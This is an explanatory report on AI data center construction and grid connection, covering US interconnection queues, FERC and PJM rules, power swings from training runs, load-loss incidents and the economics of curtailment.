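According to ASHRAE, most new 50 MW AI sites use reinforced concrete slabs instead of raised floors and run pipes and busways overhead. Many builders also order power and cooling equipment as modules, which a factory assembles while crews prepare the ground. ASHRAE says this can cut construction from 24–36 months to 16–20. A single storey is the simplest way to carry the racks' weight, but new upper floors can be strong enough too. Microsoft chose two storeys for its Fairwater site in Atlanta because stacking the racks shortens the cables between them.

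Meta has gone further. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that the company was housing GPUs in tent-like structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no diesel generators. The tents go up quickly because they only have to keep out the weather. Without generators, a long power cut stops the computers. This is tolerable for a training run, which can resume from its last saved state, but less tolerable for a service with users waiting.

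An old industrial building can offer the same advantages. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into a training site and, by its own account, had 100,000 GPUs running in 122 days. The factory provided a large, open shell, but xAI had to bring in the power and cooling.

### When the next racks don't fit

A hall can also be unsuitable for later racks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 uses the same rack format as Blackwell, as Lockwood notes, so much of the cooling can stay. But GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists the rack as 1.2 metres deep, 13 cm deeper than HPE's GB300 rack. Old halls may not have room for the extra depth, since very deep cabinets typically don't fit their row spacing, according to TechTarget's *Complexities of integrating AI into legacy data centers*.

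The power supply is a bigger problem. GIGABYTE gives a maximum of 240 kW per rack, 25% more than the busways HPE recommends for the GB300 can supply. At that maximum, the example hall could hold 36 Vera Rubin racks instead of 67 GB300 racks. Facilities Dive reports Jensen Huang's claim that Vera Rubin delivers 3.5 times the peak training performance of Grace Blackwell for twice the power. By that measure, the 36 racks would still have nearly double the peak training performance of the 67.

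Builders can also plan for racks that arrive late or change. A 10 MW hall planned around Kyber's original 600 kW would need positions for 16 racks. If the operator had to install 240 kW racks instead, it would need 41, with 25 more connections for coolant and power. The additional racks and their aisles would take up only about 40 square metres. Leaving spare floor therefore costs little, and a shortage of floor is harder to correct than an excess.

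Colocation landlords have less information to plan with because, according to Linwood, they often don't know which racks a tenant will bring until construction is well under way. Aligned Data Centers handles this with a modular design that lets customers switch from air to liquid cooling as their hardware changes, according to TeleGeography's *Can Data Centers Keep Up with AI Demand?* ASHRAE warns that cooling equipment can become outdated during a year's wait for delivery.

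### Who depends on old buildings?

Old data centers do little to limit the largest training sites. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill 21 halls like the one in the example, and few existing buildings have close to enough power for that. The companies that train frontier models can afford new buildings, and they lose time mostly when they have to redesign projects already under way, as at Temple.

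Enterprises and landlords are more constrained, though many of them need only a few racks. ASHRAE says that existing facilities can often run inference after modest changes, and air-cooled servers with eight GPUs fit in many halls as they are. Owners with weak upper floors, no water loop and no spare power are in the worst position. The lack of power is the hardest of these problems to fix from inside the building, so an old site with a large grid connection can be worth buying even if the new owner demolishes everything on it.

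## Why does a connection to the grid take years?

Companies building AI data centers typically ask US utilities for a gigawatt within two years, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). New transmission lines are five to ten years away, according to *Breaking the speed limit* (2026), a press release from Wood Mackenzie, which sells energy research. Engineers can study a request in months if nothing delays them. Most of the remaining wait comes from building lines and power plants, and from working out which requests are real.

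### From application to energisation

A developer starts by telling the local utility where the site will be, how much power it will draw and when. The utility usually studies the request together with the regional grid operator, which runs the transmission network across several utilities' territories. PJM, the largest US operator, covers 13 states in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. ERCOT covers most of Texas.

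In a power-flow study, engineers simulate the network at peak demand with the new load added and look for lines or transformers that would overload. They repeat the calculation with each major line out of service, because the grid has to keep running after a failure. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 600 MW, share the supply to an area whose demand peaks at 900 MW:

- If one line fails, the other two can carry 1,200 MW, so the area has 300 MW to spare.
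- A 1,000 MW data center would raise the peak to 1,900 MW.
- The area would need two more lines. With five lines, four would remain after a failure, and they could carry 2,400 MW.

The developer could take 300 MW right away and the rest when the new lines are ready. It could also draw up to 900 MW while all three existing lines are working, if it agreed to cut its use immediately after a line fails.

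A short-circuit study calculates how much current would flow through the network during a fault. New lines and generators raise that current, possibly beyond what the existing circuit breakers can interrupt. A stability study simulates the seconds after a disturbance. If lightning briefly lowers the voltage, thousands of servers may switch to their batteries at once, suddenly removing a gigawatt of demand from the grid. PJM has proposed rules to keep large computing loads connected through such disturbances, citing an incident on 22 July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

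The utility then designs the upgrades and estimates their cost. A developer who accepts the estimate signs an agreement and usually puts up money or collateral. The utility orders equipment, obtains permits and builds the upgrades. Finally, engineers test the protection systems and switch on the supply, often in stages as the halls fill with computers.

| Step | Typical or proposed time |
|---|---|
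| Studies | 60 to 90 days as a federal target; 12 months in PJM's proposed process |
| Transformers | Up to several years |
| New transmission lines | 5 to 10 years |
| New power plants | About 5 years from request to operation |
| Whole process for a large load | Up to 7 years in some US regions |

*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026), written for the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, describes the orders that set the federal target. The seven-year figure comes from *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the think tank CSIS. These times overlap, since a utility can order a transformer while it is obtaining permits for a line. A site beside a strong substation with spare capacity may need no new lines, so two similar projects can wait very different lengths of time.

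### The queue for loads and the queue for power plants

The median wait for a power plant to connect to the grid rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Osmonbekov gives a median of five years for power plants that opened in 2025. News reports often quote the wait for power plants as if it applied to data centers.

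Power plants and large loads connect to the grid through separate procedures, though engineers study both with similar models. Grid operators have kept formal queues of power plants for decades. Most treated new demand as gradual growth for the local utility to manage, and few had a procedure for a single customer that wanted as much power as a city. The US figures for loads are therefore less complete, and a data center's wait depends heavily on its utility.

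The queues for data centers and power plants affect each other, because a grid operator can't promise a data center firm service (supply at all times) without enough power plants. Works in Progress reports that if 30% of the renewable projects that had waited in PJM's queue for years had connected, PJM's 2025 capacity auction would have cost 63% less. If only the studies for data centers were faster, data centers could still have to wait for electricity.

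### Studies and restudies

Each study assumes that the projects ahead of it will be built. In the example above, suppose a second developer wants 400 MW. If the first data center pays for two new lines, the second can connect without any more lines. If the first withdraws, nobody builds those lines, and peak demand with the second data center would be 1,300 MW, 100 MW too much for the existing lines. Engineers then have to redo the study, and the second developer gets an unexpected bill.

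Works in Progress describes an extreme case from the queue for power plants, in which a restudy raised a wind farm's share of network upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running.

Grid operators reduce restudies by studying many projects together, so that one withdrawal changes the result less. Texas began moving large loads to this method in 2026. On 18 June its utility regulator approved the first group, Batch Zero, for eligible requests of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). Batch Zero contains about 220 GW of requests, according to Bloomberg's *Exelon’s Data Center Pipeline Cut as AI Projects Face Pushback*. That is more than two and a half times the record demand on the grid run by ERCOT, the state's grid operator, so most of it can't connect soon even if the studies are finished quickly. ERCOT plans to study a new batch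 every six months, according to the same Bloomberg article.

### Phantom requests

By August 2026, US developers had requested 1,066 GW of grid connections for data centers, equal to about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of the requested capacity, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* (2026). About 12% already has firm commitments and another 17% looks likely to get them (the figures don't add up to 28% because of rounding).

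Many connection requests are duplicates. A developer who doesn't know which utility can deliver first may file the same project with several. Other requests come from speculators who have no customer and hope to sell land with a connection attached. Estimates of how many requests are credible are rough and vary by region. Techstrong IT reports that about half of the applications in PJM are thought to be credible, and a much smaller share in Texas, where ERCOT is tracking 474 GW of requests.

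Even 28% of the requests would be about 300 GW, ten times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Data centers usually draw less than their connections allow, and developers expect to use much of this capacity only years from now. Still, even without the phantom requests, demand would far exceed what the grid can supply soon.

Exelon, which owns six utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, tested its queue by asking developers for collateral. In early May it classed 18 GW of data center projects as highly probable. By the end of July that had fallen to 11 GW, and the longer list of possible projects had shrunk from 43 to 25 GW. Of the 11 GW, about 7 GW was in advanced design and 4 GW had agreements backed by about $1 billion of collateral, according to T&D World's *Exelon Weeds Out Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

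That collateral works out to $250,000 per megawatt. Meta's site at Temple cost an estimated $38 million per megawatt, so the collateral is less than 1% of the budget for a company that intends to build an AI data center, but a land speculator would find it much harder to provide.

Some of the missing 7 GW may have been real demand. An RBC analyst told Bloomberg that local opposition had probably stopped some serious projects, and others may have moved to another utility. But when Ohio Power introduced special terms for large loads, its pipeline also fell, from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned. Among the policies BloombergNEF reviewed, financial commitments had stronger evidence of success than rules that only check whether a project is ready.

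### Lines, transformers and switchgear

US electricity demand hardly grew from 2000 to 2023, and the industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", as Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov. A new power line needs a route, permits and the consent of landowners, often in several counties or states. A gigawatt site may also need grid upgrades far from its substation, because its power has to come from an area with spare generating capacity.

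TechRadar reports that large transformers can take years to arrive. They take so long because manufacturers build them to order for a particular voltage and site, and only a limited number of factories can make them. Switchgear is also scarce.

A developer can shorten the wait for equipment by ordering early, as Aligned Data Centers does, or by buying a transformer that someone else has reserved, but it can't shorten the wait for a transmission line in these ways. If a transformer takes three years and a line takes seven, getting the transformer sooner doesn't let the site open earlier. Equipment is more likely to determine the opening date at sites that need only a new substation.

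### PJM's shortage of power plants

PJM has the clearest evidence that some regions are short of generation as well as lines. It runs a capacity market, which pays power plants for promising to be available when the grid needs them. In its July 2026 auction, PJM bought capacity for the year starting June 2028. The price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day, and PJM was still 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The previous auction also fell short.

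At $325 per megawatt per day, capacity for a 1 GW load costs about $119 million a year, which is small by AI standards. A 1 GW site full of idle chips would lose more than $600 million a month. AI companies could pay far more than the cap, but a higher price in the main auction would raise bills for everyone in the region.

New power plants are not keeping up with demand from data centers. Wood Mackenzie counts 78 GW of committed data center load in PJM, against 36 GW of generation in PJM's pipeline after adjusting for how much of each plant's capacity can be relied on. About 15 GW of older plants have closed since 2022, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*.

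The shortfall may still be overstated, because it depends on a forecast of data center demand. In September, PJM's independent market monitor told regulators that developers had cancelled or delayed 4,017 MW of that demand, or 42% of the growth PJM had assumed, according to TechRadar. If all of that load was in the forecast for the July auction, removing it would cut the shortfall by more than half, though the delayed projects would add some of the load back later.

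PJM planned a separate purchase of up to 6.8 GW from new sources, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of at most $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, the full amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year. The new sources would have until the 2032/33 delivery year to start running, so the purchase would do little for a data center scheduled to open in 2028.

### Does the US have the energy but not the connections?

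Works in Progress argues that the US has enough electricity for its data centers and that the problem is getting it to them. Engineers size the grid for a few hours of extreme demand each year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. The article proposes auctioning places in a faster study process, because developers know better than officials how likely their projects are to succeed.

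An auction would probably favour AI companies, because delay costs them so much. It would also discourage duplicate applications, because developers would have to pay for places they didn't plan to use. Most authorities that ration connections use other criteria. According to BloombergNEF, Spain ranks projects by sustainability and Germany gives more weight to readiness, while the French utility EDF considers price in its tender for sites.

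But spare energy over a year doesn't guarantee spare power on the hottest afternoon, when homes and offices run their air conditioners. A data center that runs around the clock adds to demand in those hours. PJM's failed auctions show a shortage at the peak, and Works in Progress itself reports that ERCOT expects to be short in summer 2028. The argument is strongest for data centers that can reduce their draw for a few hours a year. For those that require firm service, parts of the US lack both the connections and the power plants.

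### FERC's orders of June 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between US states. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed it to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. Writing such rules can take years, so FERC chose a quicker method. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six grid operators, which serve nearly two-thirds of US demand, to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. The orders define a large load as a new customer of 50 MW or more, connected above 69,000 volts.

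FERC asked the operators for five things:

- A clear application process, with studies that take 60 to 90 days and rising financial commitments to discourage speculation.
- Standard agreements that make large customers bear the cost of the upgrades they cause.
- Rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant.
- New kinds of service for customers willing to cut their use.
- Joint studies of large loads and the power plants built to serve them.

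Majkut and colleagues compared the operators' existing rules with these five demands. They found the rules plausibly good enough in only six of the 30 combinations of operator and demand. SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, was the furthest ahead.

The operators had until 17 August to respond. FERC let them request up to 90 more days to consult their members, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs Midcontinent Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff* (2026). PJM, MISO, California and New York filed their full proposals on 16 November, about when such an extension would have ended. New England filed a few days earlier and SPP soon after.

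| Operator | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| PJM | One 12-month study for loads and power plants together; new services for customers that can cut their use |
| SPP, central plains | A limit on the upgrade costs that other customers share |
| MISO, Midwest and parts of the South | Standard cost agreements and a public dashboard |
| NYISO, New York | A new procedure for loads of 50 MW or more, with several levels of service |
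| CAISO, California | Local utilities stay in charge; a flexible connection in the interim |
| ISO-NE, New England | Customers who want firm service must bring new power supply |

These descriptions come from *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm notes that no single national approach is emerging, so developers will have to compare costs and risks region by region.

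FERC has already delayed or rejected two of PJM's other plans. On 29 September it accepted the basic design of the 6.8 GW purchase but suspended it for five months, mainly over how to divide the cost. On 9 October it rejected most of a plan to curtail new large loads that had no matching generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

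PJM says its new study process should be twice as fast. It would replace three full impact studies with a screening stage and a single study. But PJM doesn't expect to open the first round until late November 2027, so developers in that round would get their results in late 2028 at the earliest. Some would then have to wait for construction. The orders may shorten the wait for a connection around the end of the decade, but they will do little for sites due to open in 2027. Wilson and Li also expect the immediate effect to be limited.

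### Connection times by region

Waits are hard to compare across borders, because some authorities count from the first application and others from a signed agreement. The rules themselves are easier to compare:

| Region | How large loads connect in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| PJM | Through the local utility, with a joint 12-month study proposed from late 2027 |
| ERCOT | In batches every six months; applications for the next batch in summer 2027 |
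| Ireland | Developers bring generation and match 80% of annual demand with new renewables |
| UK | National aim of 6 GW of data centers by 2030, up from about 2 GW |
| Netherlands | Congested grid, with very large sites allowed in only two areas since 2024 |

FERC's orders don't apply to ERCOT, whose grid is almost entirely within Texas. ERCOT connects power plants faster than other US operators, partly because it lets them start running before every network upgrade is complete and reduces their output when lines are full. It has no capacity market and relies on high electricity prices to attract new plants. Wood Mackenzie says prices of $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour are well below the $78 to $100 that new gas plants need. Texas may therefore connect data centers faster than PJM for a time and then run into the same shortage of generation.

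Ireland requires more of developers. A site that averages 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year and would have to match about 700 GWh of that with new renewable energy. This would take about 270 MW of wind turbines, if they average 30% of their rated output. BloombergNEF expects the rules to encourage investment in gas plants too, because the wind doesn't always blow. A large technology company can arrange both, but a small developer may struggle.

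The widely reported average wait of 6.1 years for European data centers above 100 MW comes from a survey by AVK, a power equipment supplier. Only 1% of new or expanded sites got a connection within a year, according to TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*. AVK stands to gain if developers give up on the grid and buy their own generators. The survey also relies on respondents' estimates, which are weaker evidence than connection dates from network companies, and a single average hides large differences between countries. The figure is plausible because it is close to the longest US waits, but it is too uncertain to show that Europe is slower. AVK's report also suggests that the UK will probably miss its 6 GW target.

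### Who pays?

Utilities normally recover the cost of new lines and substations from all their customers over several decades. If a utility with a million customers spent $400 million on upgrades for a data center that never opened, the customers would owe an average of $400 each, plus interest. If the data center does open and stays, it can lower other customers' bills by paying part of the cost of the existing grid.

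Grid operators are planning close to $100 billion of transmission, and much of the cost could fall on all customers instead of the data centers that need it, according to Wood Mackenzie research reported in ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. Households can also pay more without any new lines, because extra demand raises the price of capacity. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. PJM's market monitor attributes a 75.5% jump in the region's power costs to data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

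Utilities have responded by requiring longer contracts. TechRadar reports that the average minimum term for large customers has risen to about 10.8 years, from 4.6 before 2024. Lines and transformers can last for 40 years, so other customers could still have to pay for them after a contract ends. Exelon cut its forecast of data center demand by almost 40% but kept its $41 billion spending plan, so screening out weak projects hasn't yet reduced what its customers may have to pay for.

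SPP's proposal goes further by capping the upgrade costs that other customers share at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million per connection, whichever is less. The $25 million limit applies to any load above 50 MW. If a 1 GW site needed $400 million of upgrades, its customer would pay the other $375 million over as long as 40 years. That would discourage few AI companies, because it is about 1% of the site's cost at Temple's rate.

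The cost of new power plants is harder to assign. PJM wanted to divide the cost of its 6.8 GW purchase among local areas by their expected growth in demand. FERC worried that this measure could miss new data centers already included in the baseline forecast, leaving other areas to pay for the plants that serve them. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October the Department of Energy urged PJM to fix the problem and cited a voluntary pledge that large loads, not households, would fund the generation they require.

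FERC approves the charges for using the transmission network, but state regulators decide how utilities divide those charges among households, shops and data centers. Virginia, for example, has ordered data center operators to pay for their dedicated grid infrastructure. A developer may therefore finish the technical studies and still have to wait while a state regulator decides the terms of its electricity supply.

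## Can a data center connect sooner by smoothing or cutting its demand?

A data center that agrees to cut its power use for a few dozen hours a year can sometimes connect before its utility finishes the upgrades needed for firm service. A 1 GW site would lose about $19 million of computing a year from these cuts, while a month of waiting would cost it more than $600 million. Smoothing the rapid power swings of AI training doesn't get a site connected sooner, but utilities and regulators are starting to require it as a condition of connecting.

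### How training disturbs the grid

A grid stores almost no electricity, so power plants have to match demand from second to second. Generators speed up when demand suddenly falls, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (50 in Europe), and slow down when demand jumps. Power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA.

*EasyRider* reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when the GPUs in a training job pause to exchange results. At the imaginary 244 MW site with 100 MW of GPUs, demand would drop by 80 MW, a third of the total. At a 1 GW site with the same proportions, demand would drop by about 330 MW and return to its previous level moments later.

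*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements of these swings in a large training job on H100 servers. The GPUs moved repeatedly between nearly full power and nearly idle, and most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz). The paper gives the readings as fractions of full power, not in megawatts.

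Repeated swings are most dangerous when their timing matches a natural frequency of the grid or its machines, because each swing then adds to the last. Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges:

| Frequency | What can start to oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Whole regions joined by long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant, or in plants close together |
| 7 to more than 100 Hz | The shafts of turbines and generators, which can twist until they fail |

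The recorded swings are mostly in the two lower frequency ranges. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the power draw of some training jobs also fluctuates at 5 to 30 Hz while the chips are computing. This overlaps with the range that can damage turbine shafts.

In January 2019, the output of a faulty generator in Florida swung by about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but a 1 GW training site could produce larger swings.

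There is less evidence of actual harm from AI training. Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing, but the report they cite dates from 2019, before training clusters were this large. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites more recent monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, also reported in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" from large loads.

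### Ways to smooth the swings

A utility can limit how fast a site's demand rises or falls, how much it changes within a second, and how much of the fluctuation occurs at dangerous frequencies. Operators can meet these limits by making the GPUs draw more power while they wait, or by storing energy nearby.

Software can give waiting GPUs filler calculations to steady their power draw. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that multiplies matrices whenever a GPU's activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed many processor cores to check the GPUs every millisecond, and a crash in the filler work could also crash the training job. Meta has used a similar program on a large training cluster, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the power pulses from training.

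Nvidia's GB200 can hold a GPU's power above a set minimum and limit how quickly it rises or falls. In a simulation with a recorded H100 job, a floor at 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. That is the highest floor the GB200 allows, and brief peaks can reach 110% of rated power, so a 100 MW job could still swing by 20 MW. If the utility allowed swings of only 10 MW, the data center would need an additional way to smooth its demand.

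**Rack storage.** Capacitors or batteries in the rack can charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while they compute. This wastes little energy and can lower the site's peak demand. The amount of storage depends on how long each swing lasts. Suppose a 130 kW rack falls to 60 kW whenever its GPUs wait, and spends equal time at both levels. To keep the draw at a steady 95 kW, the storage has to absorb or supply 35 kW:

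| Event | Calculation | Energy to store |
|---|---|---|
| One swing a second | 35 kW × 0.5 s | 17.5 kJ |
| One swing every 20 seconds | 35 kW × 10 s | 350 kJ |
| The job stops, and the draw must fall evenly over 40 seconds | ½ × 70 kW × 40 s | 1,400 kJ |

Smoothing the change in power when a job stops takes 80 times as much energy storage as smoothing a one-second swing, but stops happen far less often. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend energy storage in the rack for the repeated swings and the GPU's own controls for starts and stops.

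A large battery near the grid connection can smooth longer changes in demand and supply the site when the grid is short of power. But the transformers and cables between the battery and the racks still carry the full swings in power.

| Remedy | Wasted energy | Equipment cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work | High | Medium | Slows training and can crash it |
| GPU power floor | High | Low | Can't meet the tightest limits |
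| Rack storage | Low | High | Takes up space in the rack |
| Site batteries | Low | Not ranked | Wiring inside the site still carries the swings |

The rankings for the first three come from Choukse and colleagues, who give no dollar figures. A rough estimate suggests that lost computing time costs far more than wasted electricity. If 100 MW of GPUs draw 80 MW on average, using 10.5% more energy would cost about $6 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. At the same cost per megawatt as Meta's Temple site, the site's 174 MW of IT equipment would cost $6.6 billion, or $1.3 billion a year over five years, so slowing the equipment by 5% would waste about $66 million a year.

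### When data centers drop off together

A short circuit on the grid can cause the opposite problem. It lowers the voltage nearby for a few hundredths of a second, until breakers isolate the line. If many data centers switch to their batteries in response, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how this happened in Virginia on 10 July 2024, after a lightning arrestor failed on a 230,000-volt line. The breakers at each end of the line automatically tried to restore it three times, as they normally do in case a fault has cleared. The line was still faulty, so the voltage at nearby data centers dipped six times in 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time.

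Many of the data centers had controls that switched the site to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, and kept it there until staff reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss of about 1,500 MW was spread across around 60 connection points, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*). A single 1 GW campus could cause a loss two-thirds as large.

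A second event of about the same size followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026:

| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Cause of the fault | Failed lightning arrestor | Conductor that pulled free of its fitting |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| When the demand returned | After hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

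In the 2026 event, data centers first dropped 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the voltage on the grid, and the high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to drop. The two figures add up to more than the total, so some demand may have returned in between. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that Dominion, the local utility, traced the fault to overheating caused by badly tightened bolts.

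Neither event caused a blackout, and in 2026 PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. But both times the data centers disconnected even though the line's protection had worked correctly. "They should not disconnect from the grid," the chair of PJM's operating committee said of the 2026 event, according to PJM.

Sites can fix much of this by setting their backup equipment to tolerate short dips and return to the grid in a controlled way, which engineers call fault ride-through. Owners have tended to choose more sensitive settings because fault ride-through can expose the computers to slightly more risk.

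### New requirements for large loads

NERC sent grid companies a first alert about large loads in September 2025, and their responses showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing loads. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven actions for those companies. For example, they should obtain the settings of each data center's backup equipment and include them in their simulations. Where possible, they should also test new sites at full load, at no load, and with the voltage 10% above and below normal. The alert carries no penalties for companies that ignore it.

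In July FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. The draft passed its final ballot in October and would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These first standards mainly cover data and connection procedures. Wharton expects minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

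PJM filed its own ride-through rules sooner, in November. PJM's September *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) also covered existing sites that grow to 50 MW or more through later changes. It put projects that had begun a connection study or signed an agreement before 1 November in a separate transition group. Egan and Choi (2026), who presented the plan, note that FERC also asked PJM whether it needs limits on how quickly large loads change their demand.

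Under these rules, a developer with suitable equipment may avoid late design changes, but it doesn't get an earlier place in the queue. To connect sooner, it has to offer power to the grid when supply is short.

### The room outside the peaks

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimates how much new demand US grids could serve if the new customers cut their use at peak times. It covers 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand. The researchers added a constant load to each area's past hourly demand. Whenever the total rose above the seasonal peak that planners had prepared for, they assumed the new load would cut back by the excess. They then raised the load until the cuts reached a set share of the energy the new load could use in a year.

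For example, suppose a grid can serve 100 GW and gains 5 GW of data centers:

- Existing demand is above 95 GW for 55 hours a year, and in those hours it averages 97 GW.
- The data centers have to cut 2 GW on average, for a total of 55 × 2 = 110 GWh.
- At full power all year, they would use 5 × 8,760 = 43,800 GWh.
- The curtailment rate is 110 ÷ 43,800, or 0.25%.

| Curtailment rate | New load, whole US | New load, PJM | Average length of a cut |
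|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 2.5 hours |

In nearly 90% of the hours with cuts, the new loads could keep at least half their power. The 76 GW is about two and a half times the total capacity of the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

The estimate leaves out transmission. A region can have spare power plants while the lines into a particular town are full. In the earlier example with three lines, a data center could draw 900 MW only if it cut its use immediately after a line failed. Lines can fail at any time of year, so a promise to cut back on hot afternoons would not be enough. Norris and colleagues also leave out how long power plants take to start and how quickly they can change their output.

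Some of the spare grid capacity the study found may already be gone. Its demand data ends in 2024, and in July 2026 PJM failed to buy enough capacity for 2028. Data centers would also have to share what is left, and Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to roughly 300 GW of their requests, four times the study's figure at 0.25% curtailment. Norris and colleagues warn that the country will still need new power plants and lines.

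Planners also need proof that a data center will cut its use when told to, and they still assume that every large customer will draw full power at the peak, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*. Its author advises Emerald AI, which sells software for making data centers' power use flexible. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating rules in June 2026.

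### What curtailment would cost a 1 GW site

At Temple's cost per megawatt, a 1 GW site costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years. A curtailment rate of 0.25% would have these effects:

- The site gives up 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.25% = 21.9 GWh, the same as 21.9 hours at a complete stop.
- Each hour of computing costs $7.6 billion ÷ 8,760, or about $870,000.
- The lost computing costs about $19 million a year.

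The real cost could be higher. If the site earns twice what its equipment costs, the loss doubles. A training job may also have to stop completely when the grid operator asks for only a partial cut. Stopping completely during the example's 55 hours of cuts would cost about $48 million, plus the work lost since the last saved state. Inference is harder to interrupt because users are waiting, though the data center's operator may be able to send some requests to other sites.

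Connecting one month earlier would be worth about $630 million, enough to pay for 13 years of such cuts at $48 million a year, or 33 years at $19 million. A company building an AI data center should therefore accept this amount of curtailment to connect even slightly sooner. The calculation changes if the grid needs much deeper cuts than planned.

Batteries would let the computers keep running, but they are expensive for this purpose alone. Covering 1 GW for 1.7 hours, the average length of a cut, takes 1.7 GWh of storage. If batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour installed, that comes to $340 million, about 18 times the yearly loss from pausing the computers. Batteries make more sense if they also smooth power swings, replace some of the backup generators or support a service that can't stop.

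Cutting demand at the right time can also lower a site's bills. The power company NRG estimates that a large data center in Texas can avoid $33.4 million in transmission charges by staying off the grid for one hour a year, according to CNA's *US data centers slash electric bills with brief demand cuts*. Texas bases part of those charges on each customer's demand at the system's peaks. Other customers may have to cover what the data center avoids, and regulators are considering changes to such rules.

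### Trials, contracts and laws

Trials, most of them small, show that AI computers can reduce their power demand on request. In Phoenix in 2025, Emerald AI's software cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while the most urgent jobs continued. A cluster that size would fill fewer than four Blackwell racks. CSIS describes a larger test, in which the data center company Verrus and a US national laboratory showed fast cuts in demand at a 70 MW data center testbed, but does not say how large the cuts were.

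The largest contract is for a campus that OpenAI plans in Effingham County, Georgia. Under a 25-year agreement for about 3,200 MW, the utility Georgia Power could cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, leaving it with more than two-thirds of its power, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). OpenAI wants similar terms at its future US campuses, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* lists earlier connection as one benefit. The value of these cuts to the grid will depend on how often and for how long Georgia Power can make them.

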